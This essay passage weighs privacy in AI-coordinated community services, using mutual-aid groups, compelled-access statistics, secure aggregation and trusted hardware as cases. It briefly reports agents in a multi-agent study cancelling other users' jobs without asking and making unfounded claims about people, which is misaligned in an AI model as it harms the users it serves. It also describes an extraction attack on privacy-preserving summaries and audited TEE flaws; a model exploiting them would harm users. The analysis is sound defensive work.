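Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, with very weak privacy settings. At an ε of 25 and with Claude models, 48 per cent of the diseases the attack extracted were correct, compared with 100 per cent for Clio. At an ε of 50 the figure was 65 per cent. Noise can put a disease that nobody mentioned into a summary, so neither the attacker nor the committee can fully trust the summary.

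With enough data, Urania can use much stricter privacy settings. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used it to study 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. They produced about 800 clusters, such as requests for floor plans or portraits in the style of oil paintings, without looking at any individual prompt or image. The total ε for all their statistics was at most 0.04, though the added noise prevented precise comparisons on some measures. At the same ε, a single count of families among the forty households would typically be off by about 35.

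The methods in both Google studies protect individual conversations rather than people. This matters little for someone who asked Gemini for one floor plan, but a member who writes to the community's assistant every day would lose a little privacy with each conversation. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that Urania does not address the risk of collecting all the conversations in one place.

The forty households could use a fixed list like Urania's, without the clusters or language models. Once a quarter, each household could tick the one subject it most needs help with, such as food, rent, lifts or care, and the committee could publish a noisy count for each subject. No household is in more than one count, so the whole list has an ε of 1, and each count would typically be off by about 1.4. The counts wouldn't show that the bakery has closed, but the member who lost her job there could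 tell her neighbours if she wanted them to know.

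## Mutual aid and records that others can demand

Donors can learn roughly how many families need food from a noisy count, but a driver needs each family's address. Mutual-aid groups, in which members of a community organise help for one another, have dealt with this problem for generations. Since 2020 many have used online forms and shared spreadsheets, so their experience is the closest guide to what the forty households' food fund would have to record and who might demand to see it.

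### From a request to a delivery

Crown Heights Mutual Aid formed in Brooklyn in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. Its organisers described their routine to Urban Omnibus (2020).

1. Someone who needs groceries phones or emails, and a volunteer writes down what they want in Airtable, an online database.
2. The request goes into a channel called Community Needs on Slack, a workplace chat service, and another volunteer takes it on.
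3. That volunteer buys the groceries and leaves them at the door.
4. The volunteer posts the receipt in a second channel, and other members repay the cost through Venmo, a payment app.

Each step leaves a record. The database links a person to a shopping list, the receipt shows what the household eats, and Venmo records who paid whom. About 1,200 people had log-ins to the group's Slack, although only 250 to 400 were active on a given day.

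People often shared the most sensitive facts at the door. They told Moné Makkawi, who delivered food by bicycle, that they had lost their jobs or that a husband was in hospital with Covid. She didn't have to write any of this down to make the deliveries. If they had arranged their deliveries by messaging an AI assistant with long-term memory, it might have kept a record of all of it.

Groups also had to decide whom to trust. *Solidarity Not Charity!* (Knearem, 2022) covers sixty American groups from a directory of 851. On Facebook, people offering help could check a stranger's profile, past posts and home town. Some groups listed each person's name, need and contact or payment details in a Google spreadsheet that anyone could read. A private form kept those details from the public, but one administrator then had to receive and match every request. In a scenario that Knearem's team based on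 its observations, the administrator is soon overwhelmed.

Knearem also cites research showing that requests with photos or first names attract more support. People in need, like the member who mentioned her father's scan, therefore had a reason to reveal more than the group required.

### What broke down and what organisers disputed

Early in 2021, Knearem's team interviewed 17 administrators from 13 groups. All but one had started their groups when the pandemic arrived, and they generally expected to be needed only briefly. One said they had planned for a month or two but were still going a year later. One administrator had a regular she called "the banana lady", a diabetic woman who needed potassium because of her medicine. No form had asked for that diagnosis, but anyone who shopped for her might learn it. *Solidarity not Charity!* (Knearem, Jo and colleagues, 2024), the published version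 of the study, concludes that the groups were crucial for immediate needs and later developed long-term projects.

A group that expects to close in eight weeks has little reason to plan when it will delete its files. An essay by a Manhattan organiser, written early in the pandemic for the American Social Science Research Council, reported that many groups were sharing names, addresses and details of disability and income internally, without clear rules for protecting the information or disposing of it.

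Organisers also disagreed about what the groups were for. According to *We're losing our neighborhoods. We're losing our community* (2025), which summarises a 2021 study by Robert Soden and Embry Owen, groups built hotlines and systems to track individual requests, but many also wanted to tackle the causes of poverty, which created tension among members. A group's purpose affects how long it keeps data. A group delivering groceries needs an address for an afternoon, whereas one campaigning against rent rises needs a list of tenants for years. If a group does both, someone who asked for groceries may end up on a list of possible rent strikers.

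In Crown Heights, members constantly discussed how a disproportionate number of them were white newcomers, while most of the people asking for help were not. Members therefore held records of the needs of people who had no such records about them. Although everyone meant well, this is close to the subordination Kolodny worries about.

The technology kept some people out. Joslyn, Maddox and Soden point out in *COVID Studies* that most New Yorkers had never used Slack and that older people were underrepresented in the new groups. Flyers, phone calls and knocking on doors often worked better. Some long-established groups didn't appear in Google searches and distributed help through people who had known one another for decades. Such networks leave few records for anyone to seize, but newcomers to the neighbourhood may never find them.

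### Collecting less, or only making introductions

Organisers asked EFF for help with these risks, and in 2020 it published guidance that uses a fictional organiser called Layla as an example. Layla wants to connect people who need money with people who can give it, but fears that immigration officers could use her records to plan raids.

EFF advises starting from what the job requires. Layla asks for a first name and an email address, but not a surname or phone number. For each remaining item, she considers whether something less sensitive would do and when she can delete it. She replaces a public spreadsheet with a private form, even though a few trusted people will then have to check the requests. She also finds out which companies can read the data. For example, an ordinary secure website protects a message on its way to Google, but Google can read it when it arrives.

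Layla could go further and limit her role to introducing the two people by email and suggesting that they continue on Signal or WhatsApp, whose operators can't read the messages. She would then never learn why someone needed the money.

For the forty households, this would work well when one neighbour wants to borrow a cot and another has one. It works less well for weekly food deliveries, because if the assistant introduces a family to a driver and then forgets them both, nobody else will notice when the driver stops coming. Someone also has to make sure that the assistant never puts the woman with the violent former husband in touch with him.

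### Groceries in Minneapolis

Five years later, raids like those Layla had feared were a practical concern for food volunteers in Minnesota. In early December 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began Operation Metro Surge in and around Minneapolis. The Department of Homeland Security presented it as a campaign to arrest people in the country illegally, particularly those with criminal records. Sahan Journal (2026) reports that the department called it the largest immigration crackdown in American history.

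Many immigrant families stopped going out, including some who were legally allowed to stay in the country while they waited for asylum decisions. Anderson reports in *Hungry families, ICE and secret grocery networks in Minneapolis* that more than 60 per cent of one school's 533 pupils stayed at home after ICE agents shot and killed Renee Good on 7 January. The school moved its lessons online and turned its cafeteria into a food store. At another school, teachers delivered food to about 120 families a week.

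Teachers were useful go-betweens because they already knew which families were in need, and the families trusted them. TC Food Justice, a charity that normally supplies food banks, packed 815 bags on one January day and relied on teachers to get them to families. The charity didn't have to build its own list of frightened families because the schools already had their addresses for another purpose. Using school records this way is function creep, though few of the families would have objected.

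Volunteers limited what each of them knew. One woman bought groceries from a list in a Signal chat where she knew many of the others only by pseudonyms. Drivers carried addresses on slips of paper, and their training for being followed or pulled over by agents included eating the slips. MPR News accompanied a driver in Mankato who had so little information that she had to phone the client to find the house.

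Anderson's article is good evidence of how the deliveries worked and how afraid people were, but weaker evidence of what ICE was doing. Relief workers told Anderson that agents were watching food distribution sites and following delivery volunteers, and some thought the agency was using hunger as a weapon. A pastor said he had seen agents circling his church and suspected some men dressed as takeaway couriers were agents too. ICE didn't respond to Anderson's request for comment. Neither Anderson nor Sahan Journal describes an arrest that began with a delivery list, which could mean that the precautions worked or that agents weren't looking for such lists.

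The investigation of group chats is better documented. FBI Director Kash Patel said in a podcast interview that federal law enforcement had begun investigating Minnesotans who used Signal to share information about immigration agents. In June 2026 prosecutors charged 15 people with conspiring to impede or injure federal officers, and some of them also with soliciting violence or destroying government property. The Department of Homeland Security called them rioters. These are allegations, and they concern networks that tracked agents' movements, not networks that delivered food.

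The Intercept's *How Did the Feds Get Into Anti-ICE Activists' Signal Messages?* (2026) reports that the indictment cites more than 100 messages from over a dozen Signal groups. It doesn't explain how investigators got them. Investigators may have had an informer in the groups, but the indictment also mentions about twenty Signal calls between two of the accused, which suggests they had somebody's phone. Signal's encryption protects messages in transit, but anyone holding an unlocked phone can read the messages still stored on it.

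A paper slip can't be searched from an office, and an agent who takes one from a driver learns only a few of the 120 addresses. An assistant that plans every route would have the whole list in one place.

### What authorities can demand from an AI company

Compelled access means disclosing data because a court, police force or other authority demands it. Since January 2026, OpenAI's policy has been to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Content requests, such as search warrants, cover what people typed and the system's responses. Non-content requests cover account details such as the user's name, email address and payments. The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic reported for the second half of 2025.

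| Type of request | OpenAI: received | OpenAI: led to disclosure | Anthropic: received | Anthropic: led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 75 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 20 | 7 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's 62 disclosures of content covered 84 accounts, or roughly one for every ten million of the 800 million or so people who used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025. Anthropic's two content requests covered eight accounts. Anthropic doesn't give a user total with that figure, but it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, so eight must be a tiny share. National security requests are counted separately, and OpenAI can report them only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for the same six months.

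Content requests to OpenAI rose from 13 in the second half of 2024 to 75 in the second half of 2025, while its weekly users grew from about 300 million to 800 million. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic received none in the first half of 2025.

Authorities don't pick accounts at random, so a food fund for families in hiding would face a much higher risk than the average ChatGPT user's one in ten million. The figures also count accounts rather than the people described in them. If the forty households' assistant runs on the committee's account, a single warrant could expose everybody.

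Some demands for records are justified. If a driver robbed an old man after delivering his groceries, the community would want the police to find out who had been sent to his house. Sacramento's dragnet shows why members should still want someone outside the utility or AI company to check each request.

Private litigants can also demand records. OpenAI (2026) accepts subpoenas in civil cases, produces what the law permits, and notifies users first where it legally can. A landlord suing over arrears might subpoena OpenAI, or he might simply demand the records from the committee. Anthropic likewise encourages government agencies to request data directly from the customer where possible. That is a useful protection for a company with lawyers, but here the customer is three neighbours, who should decide in advance whom they would call for legal advice.

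### When deleted data stays

Deletion normally works, but a court can suspend it. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) records 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, 98 per cent of which the company completed at least in part. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The obligation to keep new logs lasted until 26 September. The order covered free and ordinary paid accounts and the small-business plan that a committee might have bought, but not the Enterprise plan for large organisations.

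The users had nothing to do with the dispute. A family that told ChatGPT about its debts in June 2025 and deleted the chat the same day could not have made OpenAI erase it that summer. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could reach the stored data, so most users probably suffered no harm, but they lost the protection they thought they had.

Investigators can also stop deletion before they have a warrant. American law lets an agency ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency seeks legal authority to read it. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. A community therefore can't rely on a company's deletion schedule to protect information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it is safer never to send that information.

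### The cost of knowing too little

Privacy advice can make a food fund worse at feeding people if it leaves volunteers without details they need. Crown Heights Mutual Aid was probably about 250 calls behind even on its best day. Makkawi sometimes had a shopping list that just said "cheese", and she guessed which kind because she had too many deliveries to call everyone. The wrong cheese is a minor mistake, but a wrong guess could be dangerous for someone with a peanut allergy.

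Missing records also make it hard to tell who has been helped. MPR News' *Minnesota food shelves shift gears and deliver groceries to immigrants in hiding* describes a food bank in St Peter whose clients sent neighbours to collect for them, with instructions such as "Don't tell them who I am." The manager expected each neighbour to shop for one family, but some came to shop for 18 or 30. She had no reason to think they were lying, but she couldn't have known if two of them had the same family on their lists, and a family on nobody's list would have got nothing. The food bank also needed some information for its own reporting.

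Fraud is a danger, but collecting names doesn't necessarily prevent it. Federal prosecutors in Minnesota have charged dozens of people over the theft of about $250 million from a child nutrition programme during the pandemic. Some of the accused submitted long lists of children who didn't exist, and nobody in the government checked whether the children were real. A group of forty households has less need of a list, because one organiser can know them all.

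Missing records also make coordinators' work harder. If only one person knows who needs what, she can't take a week off. At the Minnesota school that fed 120 families, the principal had to tell his teachers to slow down so that they wouldn't burn out. An assistant could take over the scheduling and reminders, and volunteers may reasonably think that worth some loss of privacy.

### What people in peer-run services want

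For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) consulted people who face this choice. The researchers worked with a New Jersey organisation where staff who have lived with mental illness or addiction support others in the same position. In workshops based on comic strips, 16 staff and 10 service users discussed a possible AI system that would recommend housing, benefits and other help.

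Both groups saw uses for it. Staff wanted help with notes and forms, and service users wanted a short list of relevant options instead of a page of search results. Several people said they would value a system that remembered earlier conversations. But staff pointed out that service users often hide their income or criminal record, so a system might confidently recommend the wrong benefit. One staff member who had tried an AI system for housing advice got two wrong web addresses and a disconnected phone number.

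One service user could accept their data being stored for a short period but thought a year was too long. Another wanted only their own centre or staff member to see their information. Staff suggested using initials or numbers instead of names, and ranges instead of exact figures. One staff member proposed letting each person choose between a version that remembers them and a less helpful one that doesn't.

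Nobody in the study used a working system, and the researchers supplied some example risks and solutions, so participants may have been more cautious than they would be in practice. Among forty households, initials would do very little to hide people's identities. Numbers are better, as long as the assistant doesn't hold the list that matches them to people.

### An intake form for the food fund

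Suppose the forty households' food fund delivers one box a week to any household that asks. Members fill in a paper form, because a form on their phones could link the answers to their accounts. One organiser, the contact organiser, keeps the names and addresses on paper and types only the form's numbered part into the assistant.

| Field | Who sees it | When it is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Household number, drawn at random | Contact organiser, assistant, packers, driver | Replaced every three months |
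| People to feed: 1–2, 3–4, or 5 or more | Contact organiser, assistant, packers | When the household's boxes stop |
| Foods to leave out, as tick boxes with no reasons | Contact organiser, assistant, packers | When the household's boxes stop |
| Suitable delivery times | Contact organiser, assistant, driver | The day after each delivery |
| Last week the household expects to need a box | Contact organiser, assistant | When that week ends, unless renewed |
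| Name and phone number | Contact organiser | Two weeks after the last box |
| Address | Contact organiser; driver, on a slip for each trip | Slip: the same day. Organiser's copy: two weeks after the last box |
| Volunteers who must not come | Contact organiser | When the member asks, or leaves the community |
| Whether the box arrived | Contact organiser, assistant | After two weeks |
| Cost of the box, without the household number | Treasurer, auditor | When tax law allows |

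The form doesn't ask about income, immigration status or illness, and has no space for "anything else". A member with needs the form doesn't cover can talk to the contact organiser, who doesn't have to write the conversation down. When the assistant proposes a driver, the organiser can choose another without entering a reason, so the assistant has no record that the woman with the violent former husband is afraid of one of the volunteers.

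Some households will take food they could have bought. If a box costs $40 and two households do this every week, the fund loses $80 a week, which is probably better than asking forty families to prove that they are poor. The weekly limit stops anyone from taking much more. The numbers don't fully protect a family's identity either, since a packer who knows that one large family doesn't eat pork may recognise its box.

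If the police served a warrant on the operator, they would get household numbers, family sizes, diets and recent delivery times, but no addresses. If the operator were OpenAI, they might also get entries the community had deleted in the past 30 days. To find the families, they would have to go to the contact organiser, who therefore has more power than anyone else in the scheme. A second organiser should hold a sealed copy of her list in case she falls ill, and replace it whenever she deletes an entry. Both should shred old pages on schedule, before anyone asks for them, because destroying records after a legal demand arrives may be a crime.

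## Keeping the data out of the operator's hands

The food fund's form protects families by keeping their addresses on paper, but the battery can't work that way. Every evening, its software needs data on how much power the homes are drawing before it can offer a third charging slot. The argument's fourth premise was that no arrangement can coordinate a community without also creating the power to surveil it. Cryptographers and chip makers have built several arrangements that might, because they let a coordinator compute with data that its operators can't read.

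### Adding up readings that nobody sees

The simplest of these is secure aggregation. Suppose three homes are using 3, 5 and 2 kW, and the assistant needs only the total. Each pair of homes agrees on a random number, called a mask, and keeps it secret from everyone else. One home in the pair adds the mask to its reading, and the other subtracts it.

| Home | Reading | Masks | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
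| A | 3 | +4 (shared with B), +7 (shared with C) | 14 |
| B | 5 | −4 (shared with A), +1 (shared with C) | 2 |
| C | 2 | −7 (shared with A), −1 (shared with B) | −6 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The masks cancel, so the coordinator gets the right total without learning any home's reading. Masks this small would reveal a little about each reading, so real systems draw them from an enormous range and make the arithmetic wrap around like a clock. A masked reading is then equally likely to be any number in the range. The homes also need new masks each time. If they reused Monday's masks on Tuesday, the coordinator could subtract Monday's message from Tuesday's and see how much each home's use had changed.

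If home C loses its connection before it reports, the coordinator has 14 and 2, which add up to 16 instead of 8 because the masks that A and B share with C haven't cancelled. A and B can fix this by sending the coordinator those two masks, 7 and 1, to subtract. But if C's message was only late, the coordinator can now unmask it, since −6 + 7 + 1 is 2. To prevent this, each home can also add a random number of its own and give the other homes encrypted pieces of it. The others then help the coordinator remove either the masks they share with a home, if it dropped out, or the home's own number, if it reported, but never both.

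Collusion is harder to prevent. If B tells the coordinator everything it knows, the coordinator can work out that A and C are using 5 kW between them, but not how much each is using. If C does the same, the coordinator can work out A's reading. Among forty households, 39 would have to collude to expose the other one, but the operator might invent most of the 39. Members therefore need a list of the participating meters that the operator can't alter.

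Secure aggregation can also run the count queries for the charging slots. Each household sends a masked 1 if it wants a slot at 20 cents and a masked 0 if it doesn't. When homes add noise to their own readings, secure aggregation cuts the typical error in the total from 89 kW to about 14 kW, because each home needs to add only a small part of the noise before masking its reading. But a home can still lie about its reading. A meter on the battery would show that the figures don't add up, but not which home's figure is wrong.

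### An auction with three auctioneers

Secure multi-party computation extends this approach from sums to other calculations. Several parties each hold part of the data and compute an answer together without any of them seeing all of it. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe what they believe was the method's first large-scale practical use, an auction among Danish sugar-beet farmers in January 2008.

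The farmers held contracts to deliver beets to Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed them. After the European Union sharply cut its support for sugar beet, the contracts needed to move to the farms where growing beets was still profitable. A national auction could do this, but each bid would show how much a farmer would buy or sell at every possible price, and therefore how well the farm was doing. Danisco was renegotiating the contracts and could have used this information against the farmers. But Danisco wouldn't accept an auction run without its involvement, because some contracts were security for farmers' debts to the company.

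Danisco, the growers' association DKS and the researchers' project therefore acted jointly as the auctioneer. Each held one share of every number in every bid. Suppose a farmer wants to buy 20 tons at a certain price. His computer picks a random straight line whose height at position 0 is 20, such as one that rises by 6 at each step. It then gives each party one of the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3.

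| | Danisco's share | DKS's share | Researchers' share | Height at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer who wants 20 tons | 26 | 32 | 38 | 20 |
| Farmer who wants 30 tons | 26 | 22 | 18 | 30 |
| Sum | 52 | 54 | 56 | 50 |

A party can't work out a bid from one height, because lines of every slope pass through that point. The real system also used wrap-around arithmetic, for the same reason as before. Each party adds up its own shares without seeing either bid, and the three sums lie on a line whose height at zero is 50, the total demand.

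The parties had to find which of 4,000 possible prices made supply meet demand. They compared total supply with total demand at a price in the middle of the range, revealed only which was larger, and repeated this in the upper or lower half. About twelve comparisons were enough. They then revealed how much each farmer would trade at the final price, and nothing about their bids at other prices. The auction had 1,229 bidders, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands.

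Any two of the parties could have pooled their shares and read every bid. The farmers' protection from Danisco depended on their own association refusing to help the company, which was a reasonable assumption. The design also assumed that all three would follow the procedure. The researchers describe the design as a way to "choose not to know", which suited organisations that didn't want responsibility for storing the bids.

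Bogetoft and colleagues considered a simpler method. One party would have collected encrypted bids, removed the names, shuffled the bids and passed them to a second party, which alone could decrypt them. The second party would have seen every bid but not who made it. Even without names, the bids would have shown a monopolist how farmers would respond to other prices. The researchers found it hard to say how much this mattered in practice, and they chose the full method partly to avoid having to decide. Their conclusion about cost is also uncertain because a research team did the work for free.

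Forty households could do the same with their committee, the operator and, say, a tenants' association from the next street. Each would have to manage its own machine, because if the operator installed the software on all three, it could read everything. For five neighbours bidding on three slots, paper slips in a box would work nearly as well.

### A model on the member's own device

The auction needed only addition, multiplication and comparison of whole numbers. A language model has to process messages like "could I go later, Dad's scan is at nine", and it performs billions of multiplications to produce each word of its reply. Doing all of that on shares would be very slow. In practice, the model needs the plain text, so the designers of a private assistant have to control where the model processes it.

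The safest place to run the assistant is the member's own device, because the operator then receives nothing. But a model small enough to run there is less capable, and the small models tested by Ruzzetti and colleagues were also the worst at keeping secrets in group conversations. Even small models can need a lot of memory. The Irish Times (2026) reported that Muse Glimmer, which Meta designed to run locally, needs about 24 to 32 gigabytes, which was too much for the columnist's laptop and is more than most phones have.

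If only some members can afford such a machine, the community might buy one and put it in a shared room. This would keep everybody's messages from the software company, but whoever maintains the computer could read them, and that person is likely to be an organiser.

A small model is better suited to the narrow job suggested earlier, turning a member's message into the three boxes of a charging form. The boxes hold little information that could leak, and secure aggregation could count the requests. This approach helps much less with the woman who needs a driver other than her former husband, because the person or program that assigns drivers has to know whom to avoid.

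### Hardware that shuts out its owner

Companies that want to offer a large model without reading people's messages have turned to trusted execution environments. In these protected areas of a computer, the chip encrypts the memory so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. WhatsApp uses them for Private Processing, which can summarise unread messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains how the system works.

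1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it is running the real WhatsApp but not whose phone it is.
2. It connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta.
3. The protected machine sends an attestation, a report signed with a key built into its chip. The report includes a fingerprint of the software on the machine.
4. The phone checks the signature, and checks that the fingerprint appears in a public log kept by a third party, currently Cloudflare.
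5. The phone sends the messages, encrypted so that only the protected machine can read them. The model replies, and the machine keeps nothing.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, and Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, work in broadly the same way. But Apple designs its own server chips, so its users have to trust one company as both operator and hardware maker, while WhatsApp's users rely on AMD and Nvidia for the hardware and Meta for the software.

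The attestation proves to a phone that a genuine chip is running software listed in the log, but not that the software is harmless. Independent experts have to check that by examining the published program and confirming that it matches the fingerprint. The log makes secret tampering riskier, because Meta can't quietly give one user a different version. The forty households couldn't check any of this themselves, but they would be using the same software as everybody else, which is some comfort.

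Some information could still leak. AMD doesn't promise protection against some side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from traces such as how a program uses the processor's memory cache. The Nvidia chips that Meta uses don't encrypt their memory or the link between chips that work together. To protect this data, Meta relies partly on the speed of these connections and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. The relay company can see that a phone is using the service, but not what it sends.

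Web searches are a more ordinary risk. If the model needs current information, it sends Meta a plain-text query of up to 100 characters, which Meta forwards to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, and users can turn searches off. But a query about parking for chemotherapy patients at a small local hospital might identify Mr Ali to anyone who knows the area.

Attackers can also exploit mistakes in the software around the chip. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the machine loaded some settings after taking its software's fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to add code that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the attestation.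 In another, an attacker who broke into one protected machine could have reused its attestation indefinitely to make a fake server look genuine.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and explained why it left the other eight, all minor, unfixed. Trail of Bits attributes the faults to how the system was built, not to the underlying idea, but expects other companies to make the same errors. That seems a good reason to prefer a system that outsiders have audited while still assuming the audit missed some faults.

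### An assistant that has to remember

WhatsApp's system doesn't retain a request after replying to it. That works for summarising messages, but a coordinator has to keep track of whose turn it is and who has medical priority. Muse is closer to what a community would need, because it stores a user's data for months. Meta has promised a later version with encryption that prevents even the company from reading the data, which implies that Meta can technically access the machines in the version it launched.

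The separation between those machines has also had at least one serious flaw. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that it could have let a Muse user reach sensitive databases inside Meta. Meta fixed the flaw before launch, but it shows why separate virtual machines protect data less well than encryption with a key the company doesn't have.

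Encrypting the machine wouldn't hide what an agent does outside it. If Muse emails a clinic to move an appointment, the clinic and both email companies can read the message. An operator that can't read conversations will also struggle to investigate abuse. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, an analysis of a private chat service that Meta built on similar hardware, acknowledges that such a design makes it harder to rely on human review for safety, but says the trade is worthwhile. That may be less clear for the forty households, because if the violent former husband were using the assistant to find out when his former wife is out, members might want somebody to be able to read his conversations.

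### Court orders for data the company can't read

An operator that never had the data can't hand it over, even under a valid warrant. With secure aggregation, the police could get the battery's total from the operator but would have to get a home's reading from the home itself. In an auction like the Danish one, they would have to compel two of the three parties, which is easier if all three are in the same city. For a model that runs on a member's phone, they would need the phone, as they probably did for some of the Signal messages in Minneapolis.

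Protected hardware protects well against demands for past messages, provided the machine really stores nothing. If WhatsApp had received the order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats, it would have had no old summaries to preserve. A system with a memory, like the planned version of Muse, stores data that the authorities could seize, but an encrypted copy is of little use without the key. They would then turn to whoever holds the key, which in a shared assistant might be the committee.

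A court might instead order the company to change its software so that it records future messages. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the matter after getting into the phone another way, so the case never settled how far such orders can go. Meta (2025) says it designed Private Processing so that any attempt to weaken the protection either stops the system working or becomes publicly discoverable. The new software's fingerprint would have to go into the log, where outside researchers could notice the change. This makes secret orders harder to carry out, but it depends on somebody examining each new version, and it can't stop a government that is willing to act openly.

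### Forty agents instead of one

A community could also do without a shared assistant. Each member would have a personal agent that kept her data and negotiated with her neighbours' agents for car bookings and charging slots, so no single system would hold everyone's data.

This might make the sharing work worse. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two approaches in 77 simulated scenarios, using five leading models. In one version, a single coordinator received every user's request. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The researchers also tested separate agents that couldn't message one another, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per version.

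The scenarios covered four kinds of shared resource. Researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Programmers tried to get fixes into a software release before a deadline. Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving another patient's appointment. Groups ordered food or booked travel together. The table shows results for two of Anthropic's models in the first three settings. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

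| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the food and travel scenarios, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents. Without messages, agents sharing the computing budget achieved 7 per cent of the best result with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

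The agents failed in ways that neighbours might recognise. In the computing scenarios, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Some models' agents repeatedly cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, though Opus 5's never did. In the food and travel scenarios, the agent that placed the order had usually been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases the message wasn't yet in the text it was working from when it ordered. In more than half of those runs with Anthropic's models, the agent also made an unfounded claim about a person.

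Much of the damage could be repaired. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 for Sonnet 5. Both scored higher than the coordinator, although it didn't get the new instructions. With the computing budget, adding a lead agent helped at every team size. When told to rank jobs by value, teams of four or eight with a lead did better than the coordinator. In the food and travel scenarios, software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages turned 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs into successes.

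Paliskara and colleagues didn't measure privacy, so their study can show the possible drawbacks of decentralisation but not its privacy benefits. The results suggest that a community that gives everybody an agent still needs clear rules and perhaps a lead, who would have some of the information a coordinator has. The agents in the scenarios also had to settle priorities through open-ended messages, whereas agents sharing a battery with a published rota would have much less to negotiate.

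Separate agents don't necessarily keep secrets, either. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, had groups of five agents schedule meetings while each kept its own user's calendar private. They estimated how much the agents learned about one another's calendars from the conversation. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave away more than three times as much as GPT-5.4 Mini. Saying little had a price for GPT-5.4 Mini, which caused the most unnecessary disruption when some appointments were costlier to move than others, and spread it least fairly. But Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less in those tests and caused the least disruption, so discretion and good scheduling aren't always in conflict. (It arranged only 77 per cent of its meetings, and the disruption figure leaves out the ones that failed.)

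When an agent bargains, it reveals information to the neighbours' agents, and so perhaps to the neighbours. For someone hiding from a person on the same street, that may be worse than telling a distant company. If all forty households chose Muse, Meta would host all forty agents, so members would have taken on the troubles of decentralisation while their data stayed with one operator.

### What each design protects

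The fourth premise is false for the battery. With secure aggregation and a published rule, forty households could share the charging slots while the operator and the organisers learned little more than totals and who got a slot. The cryptography is well understood, though somebody would have to set it up and maintain it. No design here refutes the premise for lifts or rent, because a driver has to know the address and somebody has to judge the application. Hiding the data from the software company would not reduce what those people know.

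The table compares the designs, assuming that the software and hardware work as intended.

| Design | Operator | Organisers | Other members | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant on an ordinary cloud service | Can read everything | Can read whatever their account allows | Learn what the assistant tells them | Can demand everything from the operator |
| Secure aggregation | Learns the total | Learn the total | Learn any total that the community publishes; could expose a home only if all the others colluded | Get the total from the operator, and readings only from each home |
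| Computation split among three parties | Learns the result; could read all the data with one other party's help | The same, if they are one of the three | Learn their own result and the price | Get the result, or all the data by compelling two parties |
| Model on each member's device, which sends only a form | Receives the form | Can read the form | Learn nothing unless they use the same device | Get forms from the operator, and conversations only from devices |
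| Protected hardware that stores nothing | Cannot read messages, but receives any web searches | Learn what the assistant sends them | Learn what the assistant tells them | Get few or no past messages from the operator, but can search phones |
| Personal agents that bargain with one another | Can read its own customers' data, which may be everybody's | Learn what the agents tell them | Learn what the agents reveal while bargaining | Can demand each account, perhaps all from one company |

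## Enforcing shared rules and controlling the assistant

With secure aggregation, the forty households can learn how much power they used in total last night, but not who charged a car without a slot. Any community that shares things needs a way to notice when somebody takes too much and to respond without starting a feud. If an assistant monitors this, members also need a way to check the people who can question it.

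### What kept the canals working

In *Governing the commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) examined shared resources that had lasted for generations, including Swiss pastures, Japanese forests and Spanish irrigation canals. All these communities put real effort into checking how people used the resource. The checking was done by the users or by guards who answered to them, and penalties usually started small. Ostrom listed both features among eight "design principles", which she called speculative.

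Around Valencia, farmers have shared scarce river water for more than five centuries. In the usual dry conditions, the farmers along each channel take water in a fixed order. When his turn comes, a farmer opens his gate and takes as much as he needs, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he has to wait for the next round. So the next farmer in line stays near his own gate, where he can easily watch the man ahead, and the man ahead can see whether the next farmer opens his gate too soon.

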